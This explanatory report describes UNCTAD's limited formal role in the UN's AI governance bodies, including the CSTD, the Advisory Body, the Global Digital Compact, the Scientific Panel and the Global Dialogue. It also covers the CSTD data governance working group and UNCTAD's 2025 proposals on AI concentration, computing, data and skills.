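# UNCTAD's role in the UN's work on AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

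## What UNCTAD is, and the UN bodies created to deal with AI

UN Trade and Development, formally the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), is the UN's Geneva-based body for trade and development. Since 2023 the UN has set up a few institutions to deal with artificial intelligence, starting with a temporary group of advisers. Governments then adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, and under it created a panel of scientists and a yearly conference on AI governance. UNCTAD runs none of these. It formally takes part in the UN's work on AI mainly through an older and less prominent body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which it serves as secretariat.

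### UNCTAD and the commission it serves

The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, created UNCTAD in 1964. Developing countries, many of them newly independent, had pressed for a forum to debate the terms on which they traded. UNCTAD still reports to the Assembly. Its staff publish research on trade, investment, finance and technology, support negotiations among governments, and give technical assistance to developing countries.

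UNCTAD cannot make rules that bind states or companies, and it cannot inspect or penalise anyone. At most, it can help governments agree on an idea, which others with legal authority must then act on. For example, governments agreed on the principle of tariff preferences for developing countries at UNCTAD's 1968 conference in New Delhi. The parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gave legal permission for the preferences three years later, and the richer countries then designed their own schemes.

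UNCTAD's technical assistance can be small. In the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), the Secretary-General reported that UNCTAD had completed a pilot project on technology assessment in three African countries. The project trained officials to judge the social, environmental and economic effects of adopting new technologies. UNCTAD's mentoring programme with Okayama University in Japan had reached a little over 34 young women scientists since 2020. UNCTAD also reviews individual countries' science and innovation policies and recommends changes.

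The CSTD is a committee of 43 member states. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) elects the members, and the committee reports to ECOSOC. The Secretary-General describes the CSTD as the UN's focal point for science, technology and innovation for sustainable development. In practice, governments use it to compare experience and discuss the effects new technologies may have. In 2006 the General Assembly also asked ECOSOC to oversee, through the CSTD, how the whole UN system follows up the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the two-part conference of 2003 and 2005 that set the UN's goals for spreading digital technology.

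The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) met from 20 to 24 April 2026, with science, technology and innovation "in the age of artificial intelligence" as its priority theme, according to its *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). It adopted two draft resolutions, one on WSIS and one on science and technology for development, and recommended them to ECOSOC, which makes the final decision on the Commission's texts. The Commission chose data governance as the theme for its 2027 session.

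As secretariat, UNCTAD organises the commission's sessions, keeps the documents, prepares background papers on the priority themes and carries out follow-up projects, on which it reports to the commission. In 2024, for example, the CSTD's two themes were data for development and global cooperation in science and technology, and UNCTAD published a study on each. UNCTAD's staff have no vote, but their work gives them some say over which facts and options delegates have in front of them when they negotiate.

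### The Advisory Body, 2023–2024

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) in October 2023 to recommend how the world might govern AI. Its terms of reference, annexed to the Advisory Body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a member who acted as secretary. Guterres chose them from member states' nominations and a public call. Slides for the report on UNCTAD's website give the number of nominees as more than 1,800 from 128 countries, while a United Nations web page gives over 2,000.

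All the members served in a personal capacity and could only advise. They had to give the Secretary-General and the member states a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by the end of August 2024. The final report came out in September 2024. A small donor-funded team in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported them.

UNCTAD played a small part in the Advisory Body's work. None of the 39 people on the membership list came from UNCTAD, and the supporting team was based outside it. The Advisory Body listed a session with the CSTD on 16 April 2024 among its consultations, but it held more than 40 that year, with hosts including the World Economic Forum and the Russian Internet Governance Forum. UNCTAD was also one of 44 UN entities that answered a survey of the UN system's documents on AI governance in February 2024, and the Advisory Body used the results.

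In the final report the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence mentioned UNCTAD in about ten places, several of them duplicates, because the executive summary repeats the main text. Most are entries in lists:

- Paragraph 108(d), repeated in paragraph xxxii of the summary, suggests UNCTAD's eWeek, a conference on the digital economy, as one of four existing meetings where companies and civil society could discuss AI policy.
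- Footnotes 5 and 29 put UNCTAD with three other UN bodies that could brief governments on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
- Footnotes 7 and 41 give the UNCTAD Virtual Institute as an example of UN training work.
- Footnote 17 records UNCTAD's answer to the 2024 survey.
- Footnote 39 cites UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* for the finding that two countries account for half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very largest kind.
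- Paragraph lxii includes UNCTAD among six organisations that could lend staff to a new AI office in the UN Secretariat.
- Box 15, a list of possible first-year tasks for that office, proposes a steering committee under the joint lead of the AI office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNCTAD, UNESCO and other UN entities. The committee would speed up the UN's work on AI and review progress every three months.

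Only the last of these would have given UNCTAD a share in running anything. In paragraphs lv and 174, the Advisory Body noted that the CSTD and the UN Statistical Commission already had data for development and data on the Sustainable Development Goals on their agendas.

Neither name appears in the text of the seven formal recommendations. The sixth, for a global framework on AI training data, is probably the closest to UNCTAD's field, since UNCTAD had worked on data and development for years. The Advisory Body suggested that a different agency, the UN Commission on International Trade Law, might start that process. It named the ITU and UNESCO as examples of agencies that could support the future scientific panel.

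### The Compact

The UN General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a wider agreement on reforming international cooperation. The Compact is not a treaty, so its commitments bind governments politically but not legally. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments limited those commitments to the non-military domain and aimed to close digital divides between and within countries. They also decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and left the details for later negotiation. The General Assembly will hold a high-level review of progress on the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

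In paragraph 48, governments asked the CSTD to set up a working group on data governance. UNCTAD is involved as the commission's secretariat. The closing part on follow-up mentions UNCTAD by name, along with the ITU, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO, as one of the entities whose contribution to digital cooperation governments recognised, though this acknowledges UNCTAD's role more than it assigns it a task. The passage that creates the scientific panel and the dialogue mentions neither UNCTAD nor the CSTD.

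The Compact assigned UNCTAD's side of the UN work on data, but not on AI as such. The two subjects overlap considerably because developers build AI systems from data, but governments set up a separate process for each, with separate support.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The details took another eleven months to settle. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). Neither UNCTAD nor the CSTD appears in it. The ITU does, because the Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue alongside that agency's annual AI for Good summit.

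The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years; the first term began in February 2026. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where they see a need. The UN General Assembly required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the evidence to governments but cannot recommend policies. The Panel presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

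UNCTAD had no formal part in choosing these people. The resolution required the Secretary-General to run an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system, including UNCTAD's economists, may not serve. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an "independent review process". The ITU did not name the reviewers, so UNCTAD could have contributed informally, though nothing in the resolution or the ITU's account suggests that it did.

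The Dialogue is a meeting with no fixed membership, open to all governments and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. Participants meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, to compare approaches to AI governance and discuss cooperation. The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems and human rights. The subject closest to UNCTAD's work is the gap in AI capacity between countries, including access to powerful computers and the skills to use them.

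Diplomats launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reported. The first full session, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In its notice of the meeting, the United Nations (2026) listed four offices as the joint secretariat, and UNCTAD was not one of them. The notice set the next session for May 2027 in New York.

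The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The President of the General Assembly appoints its two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The 2027 session is a little closer to a negotiation, because its co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will inform the Compact's review, where the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

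Paragraph 9 of the resolution gives UNCTAD a possible role. In it, the Assembly encouraged the UN's agencies, programmes and "other entities" to take account of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity, and it mentioned research, mapping, reporting and tailored assistance as ways to do so. UNCTAD already does this kind of work, but the invitation covers the whole UN system, and each body can act on it only within its existing mandate and resources. The resolution does not include the steering committee that the Advisory Body had wanted UNCTAD to help lead.

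The table shows UNCTAD's formal position. It includes the CSTD for comparison, as the only body listed that has UNCTAD as its secretariat.

| Body or text | Date | Function | Supporting office | UNCTAD's formal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTD | 1992 | Advises ECOSOC on science and technology; reviews the follow-up to WSIS | UNCTAD | Secretariat, without a vote |
| Advisory Body | October 2023 to September 2024 | Recommended ways to govern AI internationally | Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | None; the Advisory Body held one listed consultation with the CSTD |
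| Compact | 22 September 2024 | Political commitments on digital cooperation, including the decision to create the Panel and the Dialogue | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Secretariat of the CSTD, which paragraph 48 asks to set up a working group on data governance; UNCTAD also has a general mention among contributing UN entities |
| Panel | Created 26 August 2025; first term from February 2026 | Yearly assessment of the evidence on AI, without policy prescriptions | UN Secretariat, as the Secretary-General arranges | None; UN employees cannot be members |
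| Dialogue | Created 26 August 2025; first session 6–7 July 2026 | Yearly discussion among governments and others, without binding decisions | Joint secretariat of four UN offices | None; UNCTAD is not in the joint secretariat |

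## The working group on data governance that UNCTAD supports

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data, and on what terms. It matters for AI mainly because some problems with training data are very hard to fix after training. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which one of the working group's vice-chairs heads, explained the connection in a brief for the group. Removing a person's data from a trained model can be difficult or impossible, so privacy rules have to apply before training begins. Users' prompts to a finished system are easier to control because the operator can delete them. Countries also protect data to different degrees, which gives developers a reason to train where protection is weakest. Without records of where training data came from, an auditor cannot easily tell whether a system failed because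 of its data or its design.

The Partnership calls data governance "foundational to, yet distinct from" AI governance. For example, rules on data have little bearing on whether an AI agent may operate a power grid.

### From the Compact's request to the terms of reference

In paragraph 48 of the Compact, which the ITU reproduces in *Interoperable data governance*, governments asked the CSTD's working group to hold a "comprehensive and inclusive multi-stakeholder dialogue" and encouraged it to report its progress to the General Assembly by the 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. The report "may include" recommendations on principles, links between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and data flows. The group could meet these terms with a report that recommends very little. Governments said in paragraph 49 that they would build on the group's results, among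 other work, as they look for common understandings, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*.

The CSTD's Bureau, its elected officers, decided on 17 March 2025 that the group would have 27 state members and 27 non-state members. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists seven African states, six from Asia and the Pacific, including China and India, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Eastern Europe and six from the Western group, including the United States. Business and civil society have eight non-state seats each, academics seven and technical organisations four. Microsoft, Alibaba and the online retailer Zalando hold three of the business seats. Thirty international organisations take part as observers.

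The Bureau also proposed terms of reference. The secretariat's revision of 10 March, UN CSTD's *ToR of the CSTD WG on Data Governance* (2025), listed guiding principles, including equity, which meant giving priority to the perspectives of developing countries and marginalised groups. The draft also set a deadline of 10 September 2026 for the report to the Assembly. Members set the Bureau's proposal aside at their first meeting, on 1 and 2 May 2025, and started again.

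The group's members adopted two-page terms of reference at their second meeting, on 3 and 4 July. UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025) define the mandate by citing paragraph 48 of the Global Digital Compact and list no principles. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society, a member, said in an online discussion that September that many in the group had hoped to finish the terms on the first afternoon. The discussion is transcribed in Digital Watch's *Report / Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025).

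On 23 May, between the two meetings, the secretariat asked for volunteers to write three background papers. The Chair and vice-chairs would lead the work, and the papers would become part of the group's report. More than 20 people expressed interest. Some members objected that the group had not yet agreed on its terms or work plan, and the Chair, Péter Major of Hungary, paused the papers. He also promised that the report would be based only on what members agreed in plenary.

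The secretariat had more success with an overview of data governance principles, which it compiled at Major's request from policy documents, academic literature and international organisations' submissions. Consent, transparency, accountability and human rights came up repeatedly. The group later used the overview as a starting point for its discussion of principles, and the first question in the survey on that subject was which frameworks the secretariat had left out. Some members were critical. *Submissions to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, by the Indian advocacy organisation IT for Change, pointed to tensions in the overview.

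### The four tracks and the calls for input

In July 2025 members divided the work into four tracks, one for each subject in paragraph 48. The Chair and vice-chairs chose two co-facilitators for each track, one from a government and one from outside government. The table follows Digital Watch's description of the contributions that the secretariat had summarised for the third meeting, on 15 and 16 September. "Interoperability" here means that different data systems, or different countries' rules, can work together.

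| Track | Co-facilitators | Contributions | Main points in the secretariat's synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles | Tanzania; Alejandro Saucedo, Zalando | 28 | A possible baseline of rights-based principles; trade-offs such as openness against privacy |
| 2. Interoperability | Indonesia; Renata Ávila, Open Knowledge Foundation | 31 | Gains for trade and public services; risks of weaker data protection and more concentrated markets |
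| 3. Sharing the benefits of data | Brazil; Nick Ashton-Hart, APCO Worldwide | 23 | Benefits are social, cultural and environmental as well as economic; more research needed on who gains |
| 4. Cross-border data flows | Ecuador; Wendy Hall, University of Southampton | 25 | Many existing legal tools; developing countries face fragmented rules, weak infrastructure and unequal power |

The co-facilitators wrote the survey questions. The secretariat collected the answers and wrote a synthesis for each track, which members then discussed in plenary. The first survey went out in August 2025, which Ashton-Hart admitted was a bad month for a consultation, and UNCTAD accepted responses until 7 October. By mid-November, 64 members and observers had contributed, according to the Gambian ambassador and vice-chair Muhammadou Kah, whose *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance*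 (2025) also announced a third call for inputs. A consultation then stayed open until 31 January 2026 (Digital Watch, *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series*).

UNCTAD probably has more influence through writing the syntheses than through organising the meetings. Few delegates will read over a hundred submissions, and someone has to judge which of them amount to agreement. Under UN CSTD's *Provisional Agenda* (2025), the secretariat was to present the areas of "convergence and divergence" at the fourth meeting, on 18 and 19 November. But the secretariat shares this influence with others. For the fifth meeting, on 2 and 3 March 2026, the co-facilitators helped to prepare the synthesis notes, and members reviewed an outline of the report, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

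By then the group was behind schedule. The work plan of July 2025 had set the sixth meeting before the CSTD's session in April 2026, but members did not hold it until 18 and 19 June. Major had died in the meantime, and the Bureau had nominated the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota as interim chair. The CSTD heard a progress report from the group in April. According to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the agenda for the June meeting was the "zero draft", the first draft of the report to the Assembly.

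The process is also hard to follow from outside, even though meetings are hybrid and open to observers, who receive the same emails and documents as members. Ávila worried that four parallel tracks would put developing countries and non-state participants, who have the most at stake, at a disadvantage.

### What the members disagree about

At the first meeting, the United States argued that governments should manage data at the national level, as a matter of state sovereignty. According to UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the US reasoned that countries' approaches already differ so much that the group should share information and build capacity rather than pursue universal principles. The US wanted practical work on making different regimes compatible, and it refused to reaffirm the Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria were among those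 who wanted to keep the Compact's language on the goals and on equity. Anthony Wong, one of the business members, argued that the General Assembly had already settled paragraph 48 and that a working group had no legal authority to amend it.

The short mandate adopted in July let both sides avoid defeat. The Compact's wording still applies because the terms of reference refer to it, but the US did not have to endorse that wording again.

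Members also argued over how to record disagreement. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the report to set out divergent views where consensus failed. The US held that even a summary of dissent needed consensus, which would have let any member block it. Under the terms of reference, members first try to agree on a description of their differences. If they cannot, the Chair writes a "Chair's note" for the report. Members may comment on the note, but the terms do not require their approval.

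Ashton-Hart called this "modified consensus" and expected the report to be as interesting for its disagreements as for its agreements. A drawback is that the Chair is not allowed to present any position as a majority or minority view, so delegates in New York may not be able to tell from a note whether one government objected or twenty did.

Disagreement over data flows stems from differences in national law. In *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguish three models. The European Union builds its rules around individual rights. The United States treats data as an economic asset and regulates it sector by sector. China treats data as a strategic resource and has some of the strictest rules on sending it abroad.

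Business groups mostly want data to move freely, with safeguards. In *Data governance*, the International Chamber of Commerce, which has a seat in the group, supports open cross-border data flows with protection for privacy, security and intellectual property. It argues that digital trade depends on these flows, and that trust in them is undermined by inconsistent national rules and "localisation" requirements, which force companies to keep data in the country. Among the other business members, Saucedo wanted shared definitions, records of where data came from and human oversight in place before any recommendations. Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft asked the secretariat to compile existing work first, so that the group would not repeat it.

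Some governments take a similar line to the ICC. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs IT for Change and is a member of the group, surveyed the submissions in January 2026 in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* (Gurumurthy, 2026). She reports that Canada called for strong protection of personal data but warned against localisation, and that Finland saw individuals' control over their own data as the way to achieve free data flows and fair competition. Iran instead argued that societies hold collective rights over the data they generate. Gurumurthy criticises the Canadian and Finnish approach, so her summaries may not be how either government would put its case.

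Gurumurthy argues that the group cannot sensibly settle the four tracks one at a time. Most of the value of data appears when a company combines records from many people. Consent gives each person some control over their own record, but none over the combined value. If the group decides under Track 1 that privacy and consent are sufficient safeguards, and then makes it easier under Tracks 2 and 4 for data to move, the data will tend to go to the companies best equipped to exploit it. Those companies will already have most of the benefits by the time anyone discusses benefit-sharing under Track 3. Gurumurthy therefore proposes "bounded openness", in which systems can exchange data but the law limits what the data can be reused for and requires some of the value to return to the public. IT for Change also wants collective rights in data and narrower trade-secret protection for datasets.

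Members broadly accept that the tracks overlap. Gahnberg said there was "a ton of overlaps" and described the tracks as different angles on similar issues. The agenda for the March 2026 meeting included the links between them. But this does not show that IT for Change is right on the substance. A supporter of free data flows could also want a joint discussion, so that members would consider the drawbacks of restricting data when they talk about benefits.

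Different sides also invoke "sovereignty" for different ends. The US used it to oppose universal principles from the UN, while IT for Change uses it to defend a developing country's right to control what happens to its data. A legal right may not be enough to secure that control. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ODET (2026), noted that Africa has well under one per cent of the world's data centre capacity. A country that cannot store or process its data will gain little from a rule that keeps the data within its borders.

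### One item followed through: sharing the benefits of data

Benefit-sharing has the weakest wording of the four subjects in paragraph 48. Governments invited "proposals" on interoperability and "options" on data flows, but only "considerations" on sharing the benefits of data. They did not say in that paragraph which benefits they meant or who should share them with whom.

The first question in the Track 3 survey of August 2025 was what should count as a benefit. Brazil and Ashton-Hart also asked how rules on intellectual property and data protection affect who benefits, and whether investment in public digital infrastructure could let more people benefit from data.

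Contributors answered the question about types of benefit in different ways. In a submission of 25 August, Gurumurthy (2025) drew on UNCTAD's 2024 report on data for development and argued for governing data as a resource. The children's agency UNICEF, as Gurumurthy later quoted it, wrote that data "is often taken from people and communities" and asked how the benefits could return to them. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, answered more literally. Its *Inputs to UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels* (2026) listed productivity, revenue and cost savings alongside inclusion, well-being and environmental gains.

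In its September 2025 synthesis, the secretariat took the broad view of benefits. It said that governance arrangements affect who gains and that more research is needed on how the gains are distributed. This was a fair basis for discussion, but it did not say who would owe what to whom. In November, Kah described the track as about sharing benefits "in an equitable and development-oriented manner", words that are not in the Compact's phrase. The agenda for the meeting that began the next day used the Compact's wording.

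Governments then asked for practical examples. ODET held a workshop on 20 February 2026 with members, observers and people who run "data commons", which are pools of data that contributors govern under shared rules. Participants explained that sharing benefits fairly is difficult because it requires knowing how much each dataset contributed to the result, which is hard to work out once datasets have been merged or used to train an AI system.

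One way around the problem is to set the price when someone first gets access to the data. ODET described a South African speech-recognition dataset, raised at an earlier consultation in Pretoria, that African researchers can use for free. Other users pay a fee, which funds the creation of more local data. This seems the most concrete idea in the material around Track 3, because nobody has to trace value through a trained model. But it requires enough legal control over the data to refuse access, which communities whose data is already public may not have.

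In its brief, written after the zero draft had circulated, the Global Partnership asked the group to consider payment and working conditions for the people who label training data, licences agreed before data reaches AI developers, and data trusts through which communities could negotiate together. These requests suggest that the draft did not yet cover such points fully, if at all. The Partnership quoted only one sentence from the draft, in which the drafters said that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and called for coordination between data governance and AI governance. Hardly any government would object to that, and it does not show whether or how the draft covered benefit-sharing.

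### The progress report and the CSTD's 2027 session

UNCTAD scheduled two more meetings after June. Its notice *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* gave the dates as 8 and 9 September 2026, and *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* gave them as 4 and 5 November. Both notices described the meetings as preparation for the progress report, so the group evidently did not plan to finish before the Assembly's session opened in September. It has not missed the Compact's deadline, since the session lasts until September 2027. Members had asked in 2025 whether they could bring a draft to the CSTD's 2027 session instead of its 2026 one, and the later meetings suggest that they needed the extra time.

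No finished report, or Assembly decision on one, had been found by early December 2026, though either may exist. It is too early to say what the group will recommend or which disputes will appear in Chair's notes. Members' expectations were modest. Ávila predicted an "extremely synthetic" document, perhaps under 30 pages, and Ashton-Hart thought it could offer initial findings and directions for a next stage.

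The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) will return to the subject in any case at its April 2027 session, whose theme is "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship". This wording is closer to the language of the Gambia and IT for Change, which had asked the working group to address asymmetries of power, than to the US position. In preparation, the CSTD invited answers to seven questions for an issue paper and scheduled a panel in Geneva for 6 November 2026, the day after the working group's eighth meeting.

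In its answers, ODET recommended trusted intermediaries between data providers and users, stronger incentives to share, and long-term funding for basic datasets. It also wanted communal consent to be recognized, because many African communities hold knowledge collectively. One of its examples was a voice-based emergency reporting system in Malawi. The operators separate recordings for training speech models from the emergency reports, which they usually delete after use. ODET took the governments' request for such examples as a sign that "principles-level deliberation had outrun the available operational evidence".

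UNCTAD's staff have more freedom with the 2027 theme than with the progress report, because they do not need 54 members to agree on the wording of their background paper.

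## UNCTAD's research and proposals on AI, and whether the other UN bodies took them up

UNCTAD's staff have even more freedom in reports published under UNCTAD's own name, because governments do not negotiate the text. The main one on AI is the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, published in April 2025. In it, UNCTAD argues that a few companies and countries control AI, while most developing countries have a large stake in the technology but little say over it. The fifth chapter, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI*, contains the proposals for international action.

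### How concentrated AI is

Most of UNCTAD's figures on concentration come from outside sources and vary in quality. UNCTAD reports that 100 companies carried out 40 per cent of the world's business-funded research and development in 2022. According to the European Commission's 2023 scoreboard of industrial research, US companies accounted for 49 per cent of that group's spending. Chinese companies accounted for 13 per cent, up from 2 per cent ten years earlier. These figures cover every industry, so they are only an indirect guide to concentration in AI.

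UNCTAD, citing the market analysts Jon Peddie Research, reports that in late 2024 Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together held more than two thirds of the cloud computing market. UNCTAD writes that industry spent over $340 billion on AI in 2021, against $1.5 billion by US government agencies and $1.1 billion by the European Commission. These government figures are incomplete, because the US one leaves out the Department of Defense and the European one leaves out national governments. UNCTAD adds that Chinese state-backed schemes put $210 billion into AI firms over about a decade.

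UNCTAD forecasts that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. This is a rough guess because it is based on what UNCTAD calls "various online market research reports".

UNCTAD measured computing power using a ranking of the top 500 supercomputers, in which the United States had about a third of the machines and more than half of the total performance. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) instead counted the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, public and private, and put the US share of their computing power at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. The two lists cover different machines, so the difference between the US figures does not show a trend. The Panel's list is probably the better measure for AI, because companies often keep their AI data centres out of supercomputer rankings.

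### The count of 118 absent countries

UNCTAD also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. It took this number from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which had published it seven months earlier.

The method was simple. The Advisory Body picked seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the UN's 193 member states had joined:

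- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (2024)

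Seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all of them. Another 68 had joined some.

The result depends heavily on the choice of initiatives. Governments adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions by consensus, but the Advisory Body left out all three. Including any one of them would have brought the number of countries with no involvement close to zero. The sample also contains no initiatives run by African, Asian or Latin American governments themselves, such as the African Union's AI strategy or the Santiago Declaration of 2023. And countries cannot join the G7 or the G20 at will. The count is therefore a fair measure of exclusion from the groups that rich countries lead, but it is a poor guide to whether a country does anything about AI governance.

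The wording became less precise as the figure was repeated. UNCTAD wrote in its chapter that the 118 were "party to none" of the seven initiatives, and in the overview of the same report that they "were not represented". In July 2026 the Panel, crediting UNCTAD, wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That was hardly true by then, because delegations from 163 countries came to the Dialogue that month, and more than 80 of the 118 must have been among them.

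### What UNCTAD proposed

UNCTAD organises its advice around three "leverage points": infrastructure, data and skills. Infrastructure includes basics such as electricity and internet access, as well as the computing power that AI needs. Developers use data to train and test their systems. Skills range from basic data literacy to the ability to design algorithms. UNCTAD argues that progress on each makes the others more useful. For example, a data centre would be of little use to a country with no engineers.

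Separately from the three levers, UNCTAD wants companies that deploy large AI systems to assess the systems' effects on jobs, human rights, safety and the environment, both before and after release. The companies would also publish how the systems make decisions and handle data, and auditors would check the reports. The proposal is modelled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, which many stock exchanges require listed companies to do or explain why they have not. Certification would be voluntary until common standards existed and then compulsory, with fines or limits on deployment for companies that did not comply. UNCTAD named the CSTD and the Dialogue among the places where governments could discuss common requirements, but national regulators would have to enforce them. UNCTAD (2025) repeated the proposal in a policy brief that June.

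UNCTAD proposes a shared facility for AI infrastructure, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Countries would pool money and expertise to build computing centres in several places, connect them with fast networks and open them to researchers. Spreading computers across sites is easier than spreading a particle accelerator. But UNCTAD does not estimate the cost, name founding members or set rules for dividing up computing time.

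UNCTAD also hopes the facility would counterbalance the technology giants, which seems unrealistic at CERN's scale. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. The Panel reported that five large US technology companies were on course to make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026, though not all of it on AI. A CERN-sized facility could still train specialists and run smaller models for public purposes. As a more immediate step, UNCTAD suggests that governments rent computing power and data services from cloud companies, and that developing countries negotiate together for better terms.

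UNCTAD wants to connect the many existing collections of open datasets, code and models through common standards, so that developers in one country can find and reuse what others have made. "Trusted hubs" would check quality and security. UNCTAD does not say who would run them.

For skills, UNCTAD proposes a global centre to help countries adopt, adapt and develop AI. It would be like the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and advice through a network of experts. UNCTAD also wants more cooperation among developing countries, through regional research hubs, joint work on problems such as crop disease, and provisions on AI in their trade agreements. The proposal on trade agreements is the closest to UNCTAD's own expertise, but UNCTAD barely develops it.

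### What the Panel and the Dialogue took up

The Advisory Body made its recommendations and governments agreed the Compact before UNCTAD published its report, so neither can have borrowed from it. Where UNCTAD's report agrees with them, UNCTAD probably did the borrowing, if there was any. The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund for AI, a framework for AI training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. In the Compact, governments agreed to the first two and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took the proposed fund into account.

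In their summary, the Dialogue's co-chairs described four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these included the need to build capacity as well as access, and persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that the co-chairs noted calls for more investment in all of these.

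| UNCTAD's proposal | Closest idea in the Advisory Body's report or the Compact | Panel and Dialogue, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by AI companies | Standards exchange; general commitments on transparency | Panel: assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill | Problem echoed; scheme dropped |
| Shared computing facility | Global fund; partnerships to widen access to computing | Panel: coalitions may need to pool resources. Dialogue: calls for investment | Echoed, not adopted |
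| Connected open repositories | Training data framework; commitment to open data and open models | Panel: open models help local adaptation but are open to misuse | Principle already in the Compact; Panel qualified it |
| Global centre for skills | Capacity network; capacity-building partnerships | Panel: regional training and secondments. Dialogue: capacity a main theme | Aim echoed; centre not adopted |
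| Cooperation among developing countries | General support in the Compact | Dialogue: general support for international cooperation | Echoed in general terms; trade provisions dropped |

Most of this is agreement rather than influence. The Panel wrote that developing AI "may take coalitions of countries or major stakeholders" to pool data, money, computing power and talent. This resembles UNCTAD's proposal for a "CERN for AI", but the Panel cited no source for the idea, and many people had called for such a body before UNCTAD did. The Panel also could not have endorsed UNCTAD's proposals, because it is not allowed to recommend policies.

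The Panel's documented use of UNCTAD's work is narrower. It credited UNCTAD with two findings: the count of 118, which came from the Advisory Body, and the statement that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, which UNCTAD based on data in Stanford University's AI Index. So in both cases, UNCTAD mainly brought the numbers to the Panel's attention.

CADE's account of the co-chairs does not mention UNCTAD, a shared facility or a disclosure scheme. The account is only a few paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence that delegates ignored them. The emphasis on computing power, data and skills matches UNCTAD's three levers, but almost anyone writing about the AI divide would list the same things.

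### The routes by which UNCTAD's ideas could travel

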